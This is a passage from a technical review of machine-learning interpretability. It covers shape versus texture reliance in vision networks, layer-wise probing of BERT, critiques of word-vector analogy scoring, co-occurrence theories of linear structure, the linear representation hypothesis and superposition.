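| EfficientNet (a convolutional network) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 |
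| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

The standard ResNet-50 performed about equally well with smoother textures and with a disrupted overall shape, but much worse when the pieces became smaller. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. They argued that earlier researchers had mistaken this reliance for a preference for texture. When they weakened two cues at once, networks did best with only shape left intact, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

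The comparison is fair only if each method removes a similar share of its cue. By the researchers' own measurements, the bilateral filter left 52 per cent of the texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left only 18 per cent of the shape. A network that relied equally on both cues could therefore lose more accuracy from shuffling because shuffling is more severe.

Shuffling also damages more than shape. In a 224-pixel image, the pieces of a 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide. A square of 33 × 33 pixels fits inside such a piece in only about 2 per cent of positions (25 of some 1,369). Nearly all the squares that a BagNet uses would therefore cross a border between unrelated pieces, so even a network that ignores arrangement might fail this test. The borders also form straight edges that were not in the photograph.

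Human performance is a rough check on how severe the treatments were. When local shape was disrupted, the standard ResNet-50 lost 72 per cent of its accuracy and people lost 24 per cent of theirs, a ratio of about three to one. When texture was weakened, the network lost 20.5 per cent and people 2.1 per cent, a ratio of about ten to one. By this measure, the network differs from people more on texture than on local shape. The difference in percentage points gives the opposite ranking (49 for local shape and 18 for texture), and the ratio for texture is unstable because people lost so little. The experiment refutes the idea that these networks use texture and little else, but it does not show that shape matters more to them than texture.

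### Replies from 2026

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the treatments on a common scale. They described each image by a fixed set of measurements that involve no neural network, and found a space in which the categories of untouched images are easy to tell apart. For any set of images, they then calculated *J*, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their index of damage is

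damage = 1 − *J*(altered images) / *J*(original images).

If *J* falls from 2.0 to 1.2, for example, the damage is 0.4. The researchers weakened texture with Gaussian blur and disrupted shape by warping the image smoothly, which avoids the false borders that shuffling creates. At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. This reverses the ranking that Burgert and colleagues found and suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape.

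But the methods changed along with the scale. Gaussian blur softens outlines as well as surfaces. Burgert and colleagues found that it left 66 per cent of the shape, compared with 80 per cent for the bilateral filter, so blur would also impair a network that relied on fine local shape. The index may partly measure how far an image has moved from its original, and not only how much information about its category has been lost, because Jiang and colleagues fitted the space to the same 800 images that they used as the baseline and kept up to 512 dimensions. They limit their conclusion to these treatments, models and images.

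*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed that many of the images with conflicting shape and texture cues are hard for both people and networks to recognise at all. When networks could choose among all 1,000 ImageNet categories, they identified the shape only 4 per cent of the time on average and the texture 21 per cent. Reporting only the share of correct answers that match the shape hides these low rates, because a network that identifies 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures scores the same as one that identifies 80 per cent and 20 per cent.

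Kim and colleagues built a new set of 6,000 images that show either a clear shape or a clear texture. They scored each network by the average of 1/*r*, where *r* is the rank of the correct category among all its guesses, so a correct second guess counts as one half. By this method, a ResNet-50's texture bias was 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the older images.

That result also depends on the choice of categories. The new set has ten categories that people easily identify by shape, such as clocks, and ten that they easily identify by texture, such as strawberries. A neutral score means the network identifies the two groups about equally well. It does not show whether the network would use shape or texture to identify a cat, which has both cues.

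It is therefore still unclear whether an ordinary convolutional network relies more on shape or on texture, and the answer may always depend on how researchers weaken each cue. There is much firmer evidence that networks prefer texture in the original conflict images, and that training can change this preference. Some researchers now distinguish preference from reliance. *The Shape of Events* (2026), which trains networks with data from cameras that record changes in brightness, cites Burgert and colleagues and describes its own result as a shift in preference rather than a strict reduction in reliance on texture. Others still repeat the original claim. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that deep networks often rely strongly on texture, and cites only the earlier work for this.

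### Vision transformers

Convolutional networks use small filters, so units in their early layers respond only to small regions of the image. Vision transformers cut an image into patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turn each into a vector. Attention then lets every patch receive information from every other patch, even in the first layer.

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu and colleagues found that early layers of vision transformers combine local and global information. The transformers' activations also change less from layer to layer than those of convolutional networks, partly because the residual stream carries early features forward. A strict sequence from edges to parts to objects therefore describes vision transformers less well than convolutional networks, although transformers may still build complex features from simple ones.

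The effect of attention on how much a network relies on shape is hard to separate from that of training, although researchers often say that transformers rely more on shape than convolutional networks do. Hermann and colleagues replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with attention over small neighbourhoods and trained it in the same way. The modified network chose the shape 20.2 per cent of the time, compared with 23.2 per cent for the original. In tests by Burgert and colleagues, a vision transformer did about as well as a ResNet-50 with modern training.

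Jiang and colleagues found a larger gap. At one typical blur setting, five transformers kept 83.6 per cent of their accuracy on average, while five convolutional networks kept 68.3 per cent. But the most basic transformer, trained on ImageNet, kept only 73.1 per cent, while the best convolutional network kept 75.5 per cent. The other transformers differed from the basic one in training data and method as well as design.

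Some transformers restore part of the older hierarchy. Swin limits attention to small windows that shift between layers, and CMT combines attention with local convolutions. Kim and colleagues found that both recognised pure shapes better than the plain vision transformer. Combining local features before processing the whole image may therefore help a network recognise shapes, even if it is not the only way to classify photographs.

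### Grammar in the layers of BERT

Tenney, Das and Pavlick made a similar claim about language in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), a study of BERT, a transformer that Google had released the year before. Older language software labelled nouns and verbs, then worked out the structure of the sentence, then identified names, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions referred to the same person or thing. The researchers trained probes for each of these tasks, and each probe learned how much weight to give every layer. On average, the information for the tasks appeared across BERT's layers in the same order as the steps of the older software. They also found that BERT could revise an early interpretation of a word once later layers had incorporated more of the sentence.

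Two tasks can have different average positions, such as layers 12 and 13 in a model with 24 layers, even if their probes draw on nearly all the same layers. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), Niu, Lu and Penn re-examined the evidence and concluded that it did not establish a clear separation between layers. Using a probe that also took account of each word's position, and comparing different random starting points and stages of training, they found regularities stronger than the order of the layers. They therefore doubted that depth was the best way to explain how BERT organises grammar. The claim has survived only in a narrower form, that some kinds of information tend to become readable in earlier layers than others. Because the evidence comes from probes, it also doesn't show whether BERT uses the results of one step to carry out the next.

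## Re-scored tests of word-vector arithmetic

Six years before the studies of grammar in BERT, researchers made the simpler claim that all pairs of words with the same relation have the same offset between their vectors. The best-known example, king − man + woman = queen, depends on a scoring rule that many accounts omit.

### How the test is scored

To answer the question "man is to woman as king is to what?", a program adds the offset from "man" to "woman" to the vector for "king". The result almost never exactly matches another word's vector, so the program ranks the whole vocabulary by cosine similarity to the result. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The program then excludes the three words in the question and gives the highest-ranked remaining word as its answer.

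Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) mention this last step in a parenthesis in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*: "we discard the input question words during this search". The abstract of the paper by Mikolov and colleagues that introduced the example does not mention this step.

Suppose each word has only two numbers: man (1, 1), woman (1, 0.2), king (5, 1) and queen (5, −1). The offset from man to woman is (0, −0.8), and adding it to king gives (5, 0.2). This is 0.8 from king and 1.2 from queen, and cosine similarity also ranks king first. The program answers "queen" only because the rule bars the three input words, including "king", and no other word is left. In a real vocabulary of hundreds of thousands of words, the program still has to choose among the rest, but "queen" doesn't have to score higher than "king".

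### The original results

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues wrote 19,544 questions about 14 relations, a collection now known as the Google test set. Five relations concern meaning, such as capitals, currencies and male–female pairs, and nine concern grammar, such as plurals and comparatives. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the expected word exactly, so random guessing would almost always fail.

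The vectors came from word2vec, a pair of simple networks that learn to predict a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word. The best vectors, trained on six billion words of news, gave correct answers to 66.1 per cent of the questions about meaning and 65.1 per cent of those about grammar. Vectors from an older recurrent network, trained on much less text, scored 8.6 per cent on meaning and 36.5 per cent on grammar. Grammar scores also varied by part of speech. In the paper that introduced the method, the best vectors scored 62.2 per cent on questions about verbs, 29.2 per cent on nouns and 23.9 per cent on adjectives.

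Mikolov and colleagues also printed a table of sample answers, about 60 per cent of which were correct by their strict standard. The offset from France to Paris correctly turned Italy into Rome, but the offset from copper to its symbol, Cu, turned uranium into plutonium, and the one from Japan to sushi turned France into tapas. Accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points when they averaged the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one. A single pair's offset therefore seems to be a noisy estimate of whatever the pairs share.

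### Removing the exclusion rule

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the Google test with every word allowed as an answer. The nearest word was the start word in 93 per cent of cases and the word in the position of "woman" in another 5 per cent.

Ruling out the words in the question as answers isn't unreasonable in itself, and Linzen grants that a person who understood the question would do the same. But if the program gets the right answer only with this rule, its success is weaker evidence about how the vectors are arranged.

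When the start word is excluded as an answer, its nearest neighbour may be chosen whatever the offset is. To measure this, Linzen ignored the offset and answered with the start word's nearest neighbour. For plurals, this was right 70 per cent of the time, and subtracting the offset instead of adding it was still right 45 per cent of the time. Success on plurals may therefore show little more than that "banana" and "bananas" lie close together.

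The offset did improve accuracy across the test as a whole. The full method scored 60 per cent, 36 points more than the nearest-neighbour answer and 29 points more than a method that added two of the vectors without subtracting the third. A constant offset should work equally well in both directions, but reversing the questions lowered accuracy by 11 points on average. Accuracy was 90 per cent from common capitals to their countries but only 53 per cent in the other direction.

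Two later studies also measured how the rule affects scores on the Google test. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, tested vectors of three lengths from GloVe, a widely used alternative to word2vec. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, tested word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Word vectors | Input words barred | Input words allowed |
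|---|---|---|
| GloVe, 50 numbers per word | 46.2 | 30.4 |
| GloVe, 100 numbers per word | 63.2 | 33.5 |
| GloVe, 300 numbers per word | 71.9 | 19.4 |
| word2vec | 74 | 21 |

Whether longer GloVe vectors do better depends on the scoring rule. Lengthening them from 50 to 300 numbers raised the usual score by 26 points but lowered the literal score by 11.

Schluter also criticises the plots that often accompany these results, in which lines between paired words run parallel. Researchers usually draw them with principal component analysis, which projects the data onto the two directions in which they vary most. If countries form one cluster and capitals another, the lines between the clusters will look roughly parallel even if each country is joined to the wrong capital.

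### Doctors, nurses and programmers

Researchers have used the same arithmetic to look for social bias in word vectors. The most famous case is the title question of *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), by Bolukbasi and co-workers. Nissim and colleagues re-ran this question and two similar ones.

| Question | Input words barred | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Man is to doctor as woman is to what? | gynecologist | doctor |
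| He is to doctor as she is to what? | nurse | doctor |
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to what? | homemaker | computer programmer |

An unbiased answer to the second question is arguably "doctor", which the usual program can never give. Nissim and colleagues conclude that it is unfair to call the vectors biased because the program does not give that answer. But the answers in the last column do not show that the vectors are unbiased either, because the program usually returns an input word when allowed to, whatever the question. Based on other tests, Nissim and colleagues accept that word vectors contain human biases.

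They also found that other choices affected the results. Bolukbasi and co-workers used a separate formula to find biased pairs, and applied it only to the 50,000 most frequent words. With that limit, the formula gave "midwife" for the first question, but with a larger vocabulary it gave "gynecologist", the 51,839th most frequent word. In a 2019 study of racial and religious bias, Manzini and co-workers accidentally asked the reverse of the question they intended, and still found an answer that seemed to support their hypothesis. A later version of that study reported a word that ranked 7,172nd on average among the possible answers.

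### How the example outran its corrections

The standard word2vec software and the popular gensim library both apply the exclusion rule automatically, so a user who types in the famous sum sees "queen" and not "king". Nissim and colleagues note that the original paper and several later ones mention the rule, but they believe that few people in the field know about it, and responses to their first draft strengthened that belief. They also report that the president of the Association for Computational Linguistics showed some of Manzini's examples in the opening speech of its 2019 conference, and that others appeared in popular articles whose readers could not check them.

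Teaching may have helped to spread the example without the rule. Huber (2019), in a blog post for the Netherlands eScience Center, reports that many courses and tutorials on word2vec leave the rule out. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) point out in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* that the example is also appealing because it suggests that relations between words have a neat geometry. These are the impressions of critics, who did not measure how widely the example or its corrections had spread.

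### Easy and difficult relations

The Google test also covers a narrow range of relations. Two of its 14 categories, both about countries and their capitals, supply 57 per cent of the questions about meaning. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka therefore built a larger and more balanced test, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), described in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (2016). It has 99,200 questions on 40 relations, with 50 word pairs for each.

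Gladkova and colleagues trained GloVe vectors that scored 80.4 per cent on the Google test but only 28.5 per cent on BATS, both with the exclusion rule. According to Lee and colleagues, GloVe's developers reported 75 per cent on the Google test. The scores that Gladkova and colleagues published for each relation come from another set of vectors, which they made by counting how often words occur within three words of each other and compressing the counts. GloVe's scores were high and low on broadly the same relations.

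| Relation | Example | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and country | Athens : Greece | 77 |
| Regular plural | student : students | 71 |
| Verb and its -ing form | follow : following | 71 |
| Comparative | strong : stronger | 61 |
| Simple opposites | up : down | 33 |
| Male and female | actor : actress | 25 |
| Synonyms | sofa : couch | 16 |
| Whole and part | car : engine | 3 |
| Animal and shelter | fox : den | 0 |

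Word-vector arithmetic works well for capitals and many inflections (changes of grammatical form), and badly for synonyms and part-whole relations. Gladkova and colleagues were more surprised that it failed on word formation, such as adding "-less" to a noun or "re-" to a verb. Only three of the ten word-formation relations reached 20 per cent accuracy.

Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the correct answer gets further from the start word. Inflected forms appear in similar contexts, so their vectors tend to lie close together, whereas "govern" and "government" are further apart. In their GloVe experiments, accuracy was 59 per cent for inflection, 26 per cent for world knowledge and 8 per cent for word formation.

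They also tested directly whether the offset is constant. They took ten pairs of verbs such as "tell" and "retell", and added each pair's offset to "marry". If all the pairs shared an offset, every sum should have led to "remarry", but only the offset from "apply" to "reapply" did so. The others led to "marries", "marrying", "eloped", "betrothed" or "fiancée".

Some failures are due to the questions. Rogers and colleagues give the example "trout is to river as lion is to what?" People might answer den, savanna or zoo, and no test can list every reasonable answer. The exclusion rule can also block the right answer. For "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the program can't return "white" because that word is in the question.

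Word vectors also contain some information that the arithmetic misses. Rogers and colleagues tried a method that learns from examples what the words in a class, such as words for women, have in common, and then finds the member of that class closest to "king". It was much more accurate than adding an offset, and it did equally well when the input words were allowed as answers. Word vectors can therefore encode a relation without giving every pair of words the same offset.

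### Are the offsets parallel?

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, accept that the standard score is misleading but argue that offsets carry real information. They compared the offsets with one another instead of looking for the nearest word. For each relation in BATS, they measured the cosine similarity between the offsets of every two word pairs, such as France to Paris and China to Beijing. They then shuffled the partners, pairing France with Beijing and China with Paris, and measured again.

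Offsets can be partly parallel just because all the countries lie in one region of the space and all the capitals in another. Shuffling the pairs controls for this. The pairing consistency score is the chance that two true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones, so 0.5 means the correct pairing makes no difference. The table gives the results for word2vec, averaged over the ten relations of each type.

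| Type of relation | Correct, inputs barred (%) | Correct, inputs allowed (%) | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (follow : followed) | 68.6 | 9.9 | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation (argue : argument) | 15.8 | 0.5 | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| World knowledge (Athens : Greece) | 19.8 | 20.3 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
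| Word meaning (sofa : couch) | 6.3 | 0.6 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

When the input words are allowed as answers, the program gets fewer than one in ten inflection questions right. But true inflection offsets are more parallel than shuffled ones 85 per cent of the time, which is good evidence that the vectors encode inflection as a shared direction. The evidence for world knowledge is much weaker, because most of the similarity between its offsets remains after shuffling. That similarity is also averaged over relations as different as capitals and animal sounds, so it does not show how similar the offsets for capitals are.

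Geometry explains how the offsets can be informative while the literal test fails. In the example with king and queen, the two offsets are parallel but one is too short. Fournier and colleagues found that real offsets have similar lengths but point in different directions. If the steps from the start word to the computed point and to the correct answer are equally long, the computed point is closer to the correct answer than to the start word only when the angle between the steps is less than 60 degrees (a cosine above 0.5). The average cosine for inflection is 0.295, or about 73 degrees, so the computed point is usually closer to the start word.

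By the same measure, even inflection does not have a nearly constant offset. The offsets of different pairs share a component but otherwise differ. For a relation with 50 pairs and an average cosine of 0.295 between offsets, a formula from Fournier and colleagues gives each offset an average cosine of about 0.56 with the mean direction, compared with 0.14 for 50 unrelated offsets. The claim that all pairs with the same relation share one offset has therefore failed, although a narrower claim about word arithmetic has held for inflection.

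The new score also changes which vectors look best. Numberbatch, which is built from a database of general knowledge as well as text, scored only 36.0 per cent on the standard test's inflection questions, about half of word2vec's score. But its pairing consistency for inflection was 0.924, the highest of the six sets of vectors.

### The same relations in language models

Fournier and colleagues also tested the vectors that the transformers BERT and GPT-2 assign to words before processing them in context. Pairing consistency for inflection was 0.821 in BERT and 0.651 in GPT-2, but it was barely above chance in both models for relations such as synonymy.

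More recent studies of language models mostly look for shared directions inside the model instead of repeating the nearest-word test, so their results cannot be compared directly with the scores above. They do find a similar divide between relations. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Park and co-workers found linear representations of gender, plurals and capitals, but not of parts and wholes, in the final layer of Meta's language model LLaMA 2.

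A 2025 study by Merullo and co-workers suggests that whether a model represents a relation linearly depends partly on how often the related words appear together. In the language models GPT-J and OLMo, they found linear representations for relations whose words often occur together, such as countries and capitals, but none for relations whose words rarely do, such as companies and their chief executives.

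## Mathematical explanations of linear structure

The link between how often two words occur together and how linear their relation looks is easiest to explain for word vectors. Word2vec learns only from which words appear near which others, so theorists can derive what its vectors should look like from a table of co-occurrence counts. Such a derivation is certain if its assumptions hold, but real text and real networks may not meet them.

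### From word counts to dot products

The most popular version of word2vec, skip-gram with negative sampling, gives each word two vectors, one for when it is the central word (**w**) and one for when it is a neighbour, or context word (**c**). For every real pair of neighbours in the text, the program adds *k* false pairs by drawing the context word at random. It then adjusts the vectors so that 1 / (1 + e^(−**w** · **c**)) estimates the probability that a pair is real. The dot product **w** · **c** is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching numbers.

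Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, derived the value that each dot product should reach. Suppose a pair occurs *n* times in the text and the program makes it up *m* times. The best estimate of the probability that the pair is real is then *n* / (*n* + *m*), and solving for the dot product gives **w** · **c** = log(*n* / *m*). The number of false pairs depends only on *k* and on how common the two words are, so

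**w** · **c** = log [P(*w*, *c*) / (P(*w*) · P(*c*))] − log *k*.

The first term, the pointwise mutual information (PMI), is the logarithm of how many times more often the two words occur together than they would by chance. Suppose a text contains a million pairs, with "king" as the central word in 1,000 and "crown" as the context word in 2,000. By chance, they would occur together twice. If they occur together 40 times, their PMI is log 20 = 3.0. With five false pairs for each real one, the dot product should then approach 3.0 − log 5 = 1.4.

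The derivation assumes that the vectors are long enough for every dot product to take its best value independently of the others. In practice, vectors have a few hundred numbers, while the vocabulary in Levy and Goldberg's experiments had 189,533 words. When the vectors are too short, training fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones. With five false pairs per real one, vectors of 100 numbers missed the best possible value of the training objective by 39.3 per cent, and vectors of 1,000 numbers missed it by 7.1 per cent. Two words that never occur together also have a PMI of minus infinity, which no dot product can equal, however many numbers the vectors contain.

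### Why equal ratios give parallel offsets

The formula for the dot product explains when two offsets should match. Subtracting the formula for "queen" from the formula for "king" removes log *k* and the frequency of the context word, which leaves

(**king** − **queen**) · **c** = log [P(*c* | king) / P(*c* | queen)].

Suppose "beard" is three times as likely to appear near "king" as near "queen", and three times as likely to appear near "man" as near "woman". Then the offsets king − queen and man − woman have the same dot product with the vector for "beard", log 3 ≈ 1.1. If the two ratios match for every context word and the context vectors span the space, the offsets must be identical, so king − man + woman equals queen exactly.

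Real ratios match only roughly, so researchers later tried to specify how closely they must match. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives exact conditions for a constant offset. One is that a pair's PMI plus the logarithm of its joint probability must be the same for every pair in the relation. The proof also assumes that context vectors are arranged relative to one another in the same way as the corresponding word vectors. *Analogies Explained* (2019) proves a similar result with explicit error terms, so the offsets are parallel only to the extent that those errors are small.

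Other theorists assumed that words occupy a hidden space of meanings with no preferred direction, and that a text moves through it at random. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, reject the assumed symmetry of this space because it conflicts with the table of PMI values. One can break such a table down into eigenvectors, which are patterns across the vocabulary, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. In a perfectly symmetrical space, all the relevant eigenvalues would be equal, but in tables built from Wikipedia text they vary widely.

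### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues propose a different reason for the equal ratios. In their model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and male or female, and each attribute independently affects which words appear near it. Suppose two words occur together 1.5 times as often as chance if they agree on an attribute, and 0.5 times as often as chance if they disagree. The table shows the results for "beard", treated as male and not royal.

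| Word | Factor for royalty | Factor for gender | Product | Logarithm of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| Queen | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Man | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.81 |
| Woman | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.29 |

Both ratios equal 3 because the factor for royalty cancels, so the logarithms differ by 1.10 in both pairs. The products differ by 0.5 in one pair and 1.5 in the other. This explains why vectors built from logarithms do better on analogies than vectors built from the raw ratios.

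The model also explains a 2020 experiment in which Chiang and co-workers removed every sentence containing both words of a pair such as king and queen, and the analogies still worked. In the model, every word with a gender carries information about gender, so the direct pairs make up a tiny part of the table. With 20 attributes, there are about a million possible words. The important eigenvalues are on the order of a million, while deleting the direct pairs changes the table by on the order of a thousand. When Korchinski and colleagues repeated the deletion with counts from Wikipedia, accuracy hardly fell.

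The model explains the successes of word arithmetic better than its failures. Without noise, every analogy in the model works perfectly, even when the input words are allowed as answers, but real vectors fail that test for most relations. Real attributes also do not act independently. The researchers name two further limits of their model, that some attributes form hierarchies and that a word such as "bank" has several meanings.

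### Learning one direction at a time

None of this shows what training does with vectors too short to reproduce the whole PMI table, and the table alone is a poor guide to what word2vec learns in that case. In *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) compressed the table directly into vectors of 200 numbers, choosing the closest fit. These vectors solved only 8.4 per cent of the Google analogies, while word2vec vectors of the same length, trained on the same two billion words of Wikipedia, solved 68.0 per cent.

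They replaced the training objective with a simpler one that closely resembles it while the vectors are small. Under this objective, training finds the best short vectors for a table with the entries

*M* = 2(*r* − 1) / (*r* + 1),

where *r* is the number of times more often a pair occurs than chance predicts. For king and crown in the earlier example, *r* is 20 and *M* is 1.8. For two words that never occur together, *M* is −2 instead of minus infinity, so such pairs no longer dominate the fit. Compressing this table directly gave vectors that solved 66.3 per cent of the analogies.

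The simpler objective also allowed Karkada, Simon and colleagues to calculate the whole course of training. If the vectors start out very small, the model learns the table's eigenvectors one after another, beginning with the largest eigenvalue. The time each takes is roughly inversely proportional to its eigenvalue, so one with half the eigenvalue takes about twice as long. On Wikipedia, the first three eigenvectors corresponded to biography, government and geography. By the hundredth, the words closest to an eigenvector no longer had an obvious theme.

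The average offset for a relation such as past tense is a mixture of a few strong eigenvectors, not a single eigenvector of its own, and the offsets of individual word pairs scatter around that average. As training adds eigenvectors, the shared offset at first grows faster than the scatter, but later eigenvectors add mostly scatter. This fits the earlier finding that the offsets for inflections share a component but are far from identical.

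The solution depends on four simplifications: the approximate objective, a particular weighting of word pairs, very small starting values, and smooth training on all the data at once. The researchers checked the first two against word2vec itself and found that the vectors developed in much the same way. They also gave each word a single vector for both roles and did not test GloVe. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies similar mathematics to next-word prediction, where concepts also emerge as the main patterns in the statistics of the training data.

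### Circles and curves from the same statistics

The co-occurrence account sometimes predicts a circle rather than a single direction. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, studied words that lie along a continuum, such as months and years. They found that how often two months occur together depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January and March co-occur about as often as June and August. The eigenvectors of any co-occurrence table with this symmetry are sine and cosine waves. The two strongest give each month the coordinates cos *θ* and sin *θ*, with *θ* advancing by 30 degrees per month, so the twelve months form a circle.

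Years do not repeat, so they form an open curve, with smaller ripples from the faster waves. The researchers found these shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. The circle of months remained in the word vectors even after they deleted all the counts of months occurring together, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also indicate the season.

A linear probe can still read the year from the curve by adding up several waves in the right proportions, and the theory predicts how the probe's error shrinks as it uses more waves. A successful probe therefore does not show that a model stores the year along a straight line. If both accounts are right, ordinary text produces straight offsets for yes-or-no attributes and curves for continuous ones. That would support the claim that linear features exist, but count against the claim that all features are linear.

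The proofs cover only word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, whereas a language model can use context. When the prompt makes clear that "May" means the month, the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer, but the theory does not explain how. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic that solvable cases like these will grow into a general theory, but they call the present understanding of deep learning "primitive".

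### Probing and steering in the last layer

The best-known theorem about linear features in language models comes from Park and co-workers (2024), and it concerns the last step of the computation. After the final layer, the model has an activation vector **h** for the text so far, and each possible next word has a fixed output vector **u**. The model gives each word a probability proportional to e^(**h** · **u**). For two candidate words, this means that

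log [P(queen) / P(king)] = **h** · (**u**(queen) − **u**(king)).

The dot product of **h** with the offset between the two output vectors determines the odds of the female word over the male one, so the offset is a linear probe. A steering vector for gender, added to **h**, should change those odds but not, for example, the language of the text. The two need not point the same way, because the probe is built from output vectors while the steering vector is added to activations.

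Angles within either set of vectors are also partly arbitrary. Suppose **h** is (2, 1) and **u** is (3, 4), so their dot product is 10. Doubling the first number of every **h** and halving the first number of every **u** gives (4, 1) and (1.5, 4), and the dot product is still 10. The model's predictions stay the same, but two output vectors that were at right angles, (1, 1) and (1, −1), become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), which are not at right angles. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states the general rule that any invertible linear change to one set preserves the dot products if the other set undergoes the compensating change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

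Park and co-workers used this freedom to choose a way of measuring angles called the causal inner product. It puts the directions of any two concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, at right angles. They proved that a concept's probing direction and steering direction coincide under this inner product. Lee and colleagues explain that this unites three versions of the linear claim: all word pairs for a concept share a direction, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it.

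In practice, researchers approximate the causal inner product by whitening the output vectors. According to *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, they subtract the average vector and then use the covariance to rescale the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions.

The theorem applies only to the last layer, where the model's design makes the log odds a linear function of the activations. Lee and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), which derives linear structure from how models turn scores into probabilities and from the training objective. Neither result covers the earlier layers, where researchers do much of their probing and steering. Park's version also requires pairs of opposing words, such as king and queen, and has no obvious counterpart for a feature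 such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Random vectors at right angles

Park and co-workers also reported that independent concepts in LLaMA 2 had nearly perpendicular directions. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that such results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in *d* dimensions averages zero, with a typical size of 1/√*d*. In 4,096 dimensions, that size is 1/64, which puts the angle about one degree from a right angle. Two unrelated vectors can therefore look like independent concepts.

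Whitening makes the problem worse because it pushes almost all concept directions towards right angles, whether or not the concepts can vary independently. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense* reports that even opposite concepts are nearly perpendicular after whitening. If joy and sadness were at right angles, moving an activation away from joy would not move it towards sadness, so one vector could not steer in both directions.

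A later study by Park and co-workers extended the theory to hierarchies. Because mammals are a kind of animal, the step from the "animal" vector to the "mammal" vector should be perpendicular to the "animal" vector, and the researchers' measurements matched this prediction. When they replaced "animal" with a random vector, the right angle disappeared. However, it was bound to disappear in that control. If the "mammal" vector **a** and the random vector **b** are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between **a** − **b** and **b** is −0.71, because the difference contains −**b**. Lee and colleagues therefore give the contrast little weight. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) adds that the pattern can arise from co-occurrence statistics, so it need not come from a special mechanism for hierarchies.

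These objections weaken the evidence from measurements that real models satisfy the theorem's conditions. The theorem itself is unaffected, because it follows from its definitions.

### More features than dimensions

A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* exactly perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more than *d* features, which causes some interference between the features.

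Elhage and colleagues studied the trade-off in toy models whose features they had chosen. Each network had to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list, using a ReLU at the end. In one set of experiments, the networks had five features and two dimensions. When all the features were usually active, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was active in only a tenth of the inputs, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

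The arithmetic is simplest for three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so each feature subtracts half its strength from the readings of the other two.

| Active features | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

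Setting the negative readings to zero recovers a single active feature perfectly. With two active features, the network recovers the right ones, but each at half strength. With all three active, the directions cancel, and the result is the same as if no features were active.

Like other distributed codes, this one works well only if few features are active at once. If each feature is independently active 1 per cent of the time, about 99 per cent of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one. If each is active half the time, 57 per cent of such inputs contain two or three, and the network decodes them incorrectly.

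### How many features fit?

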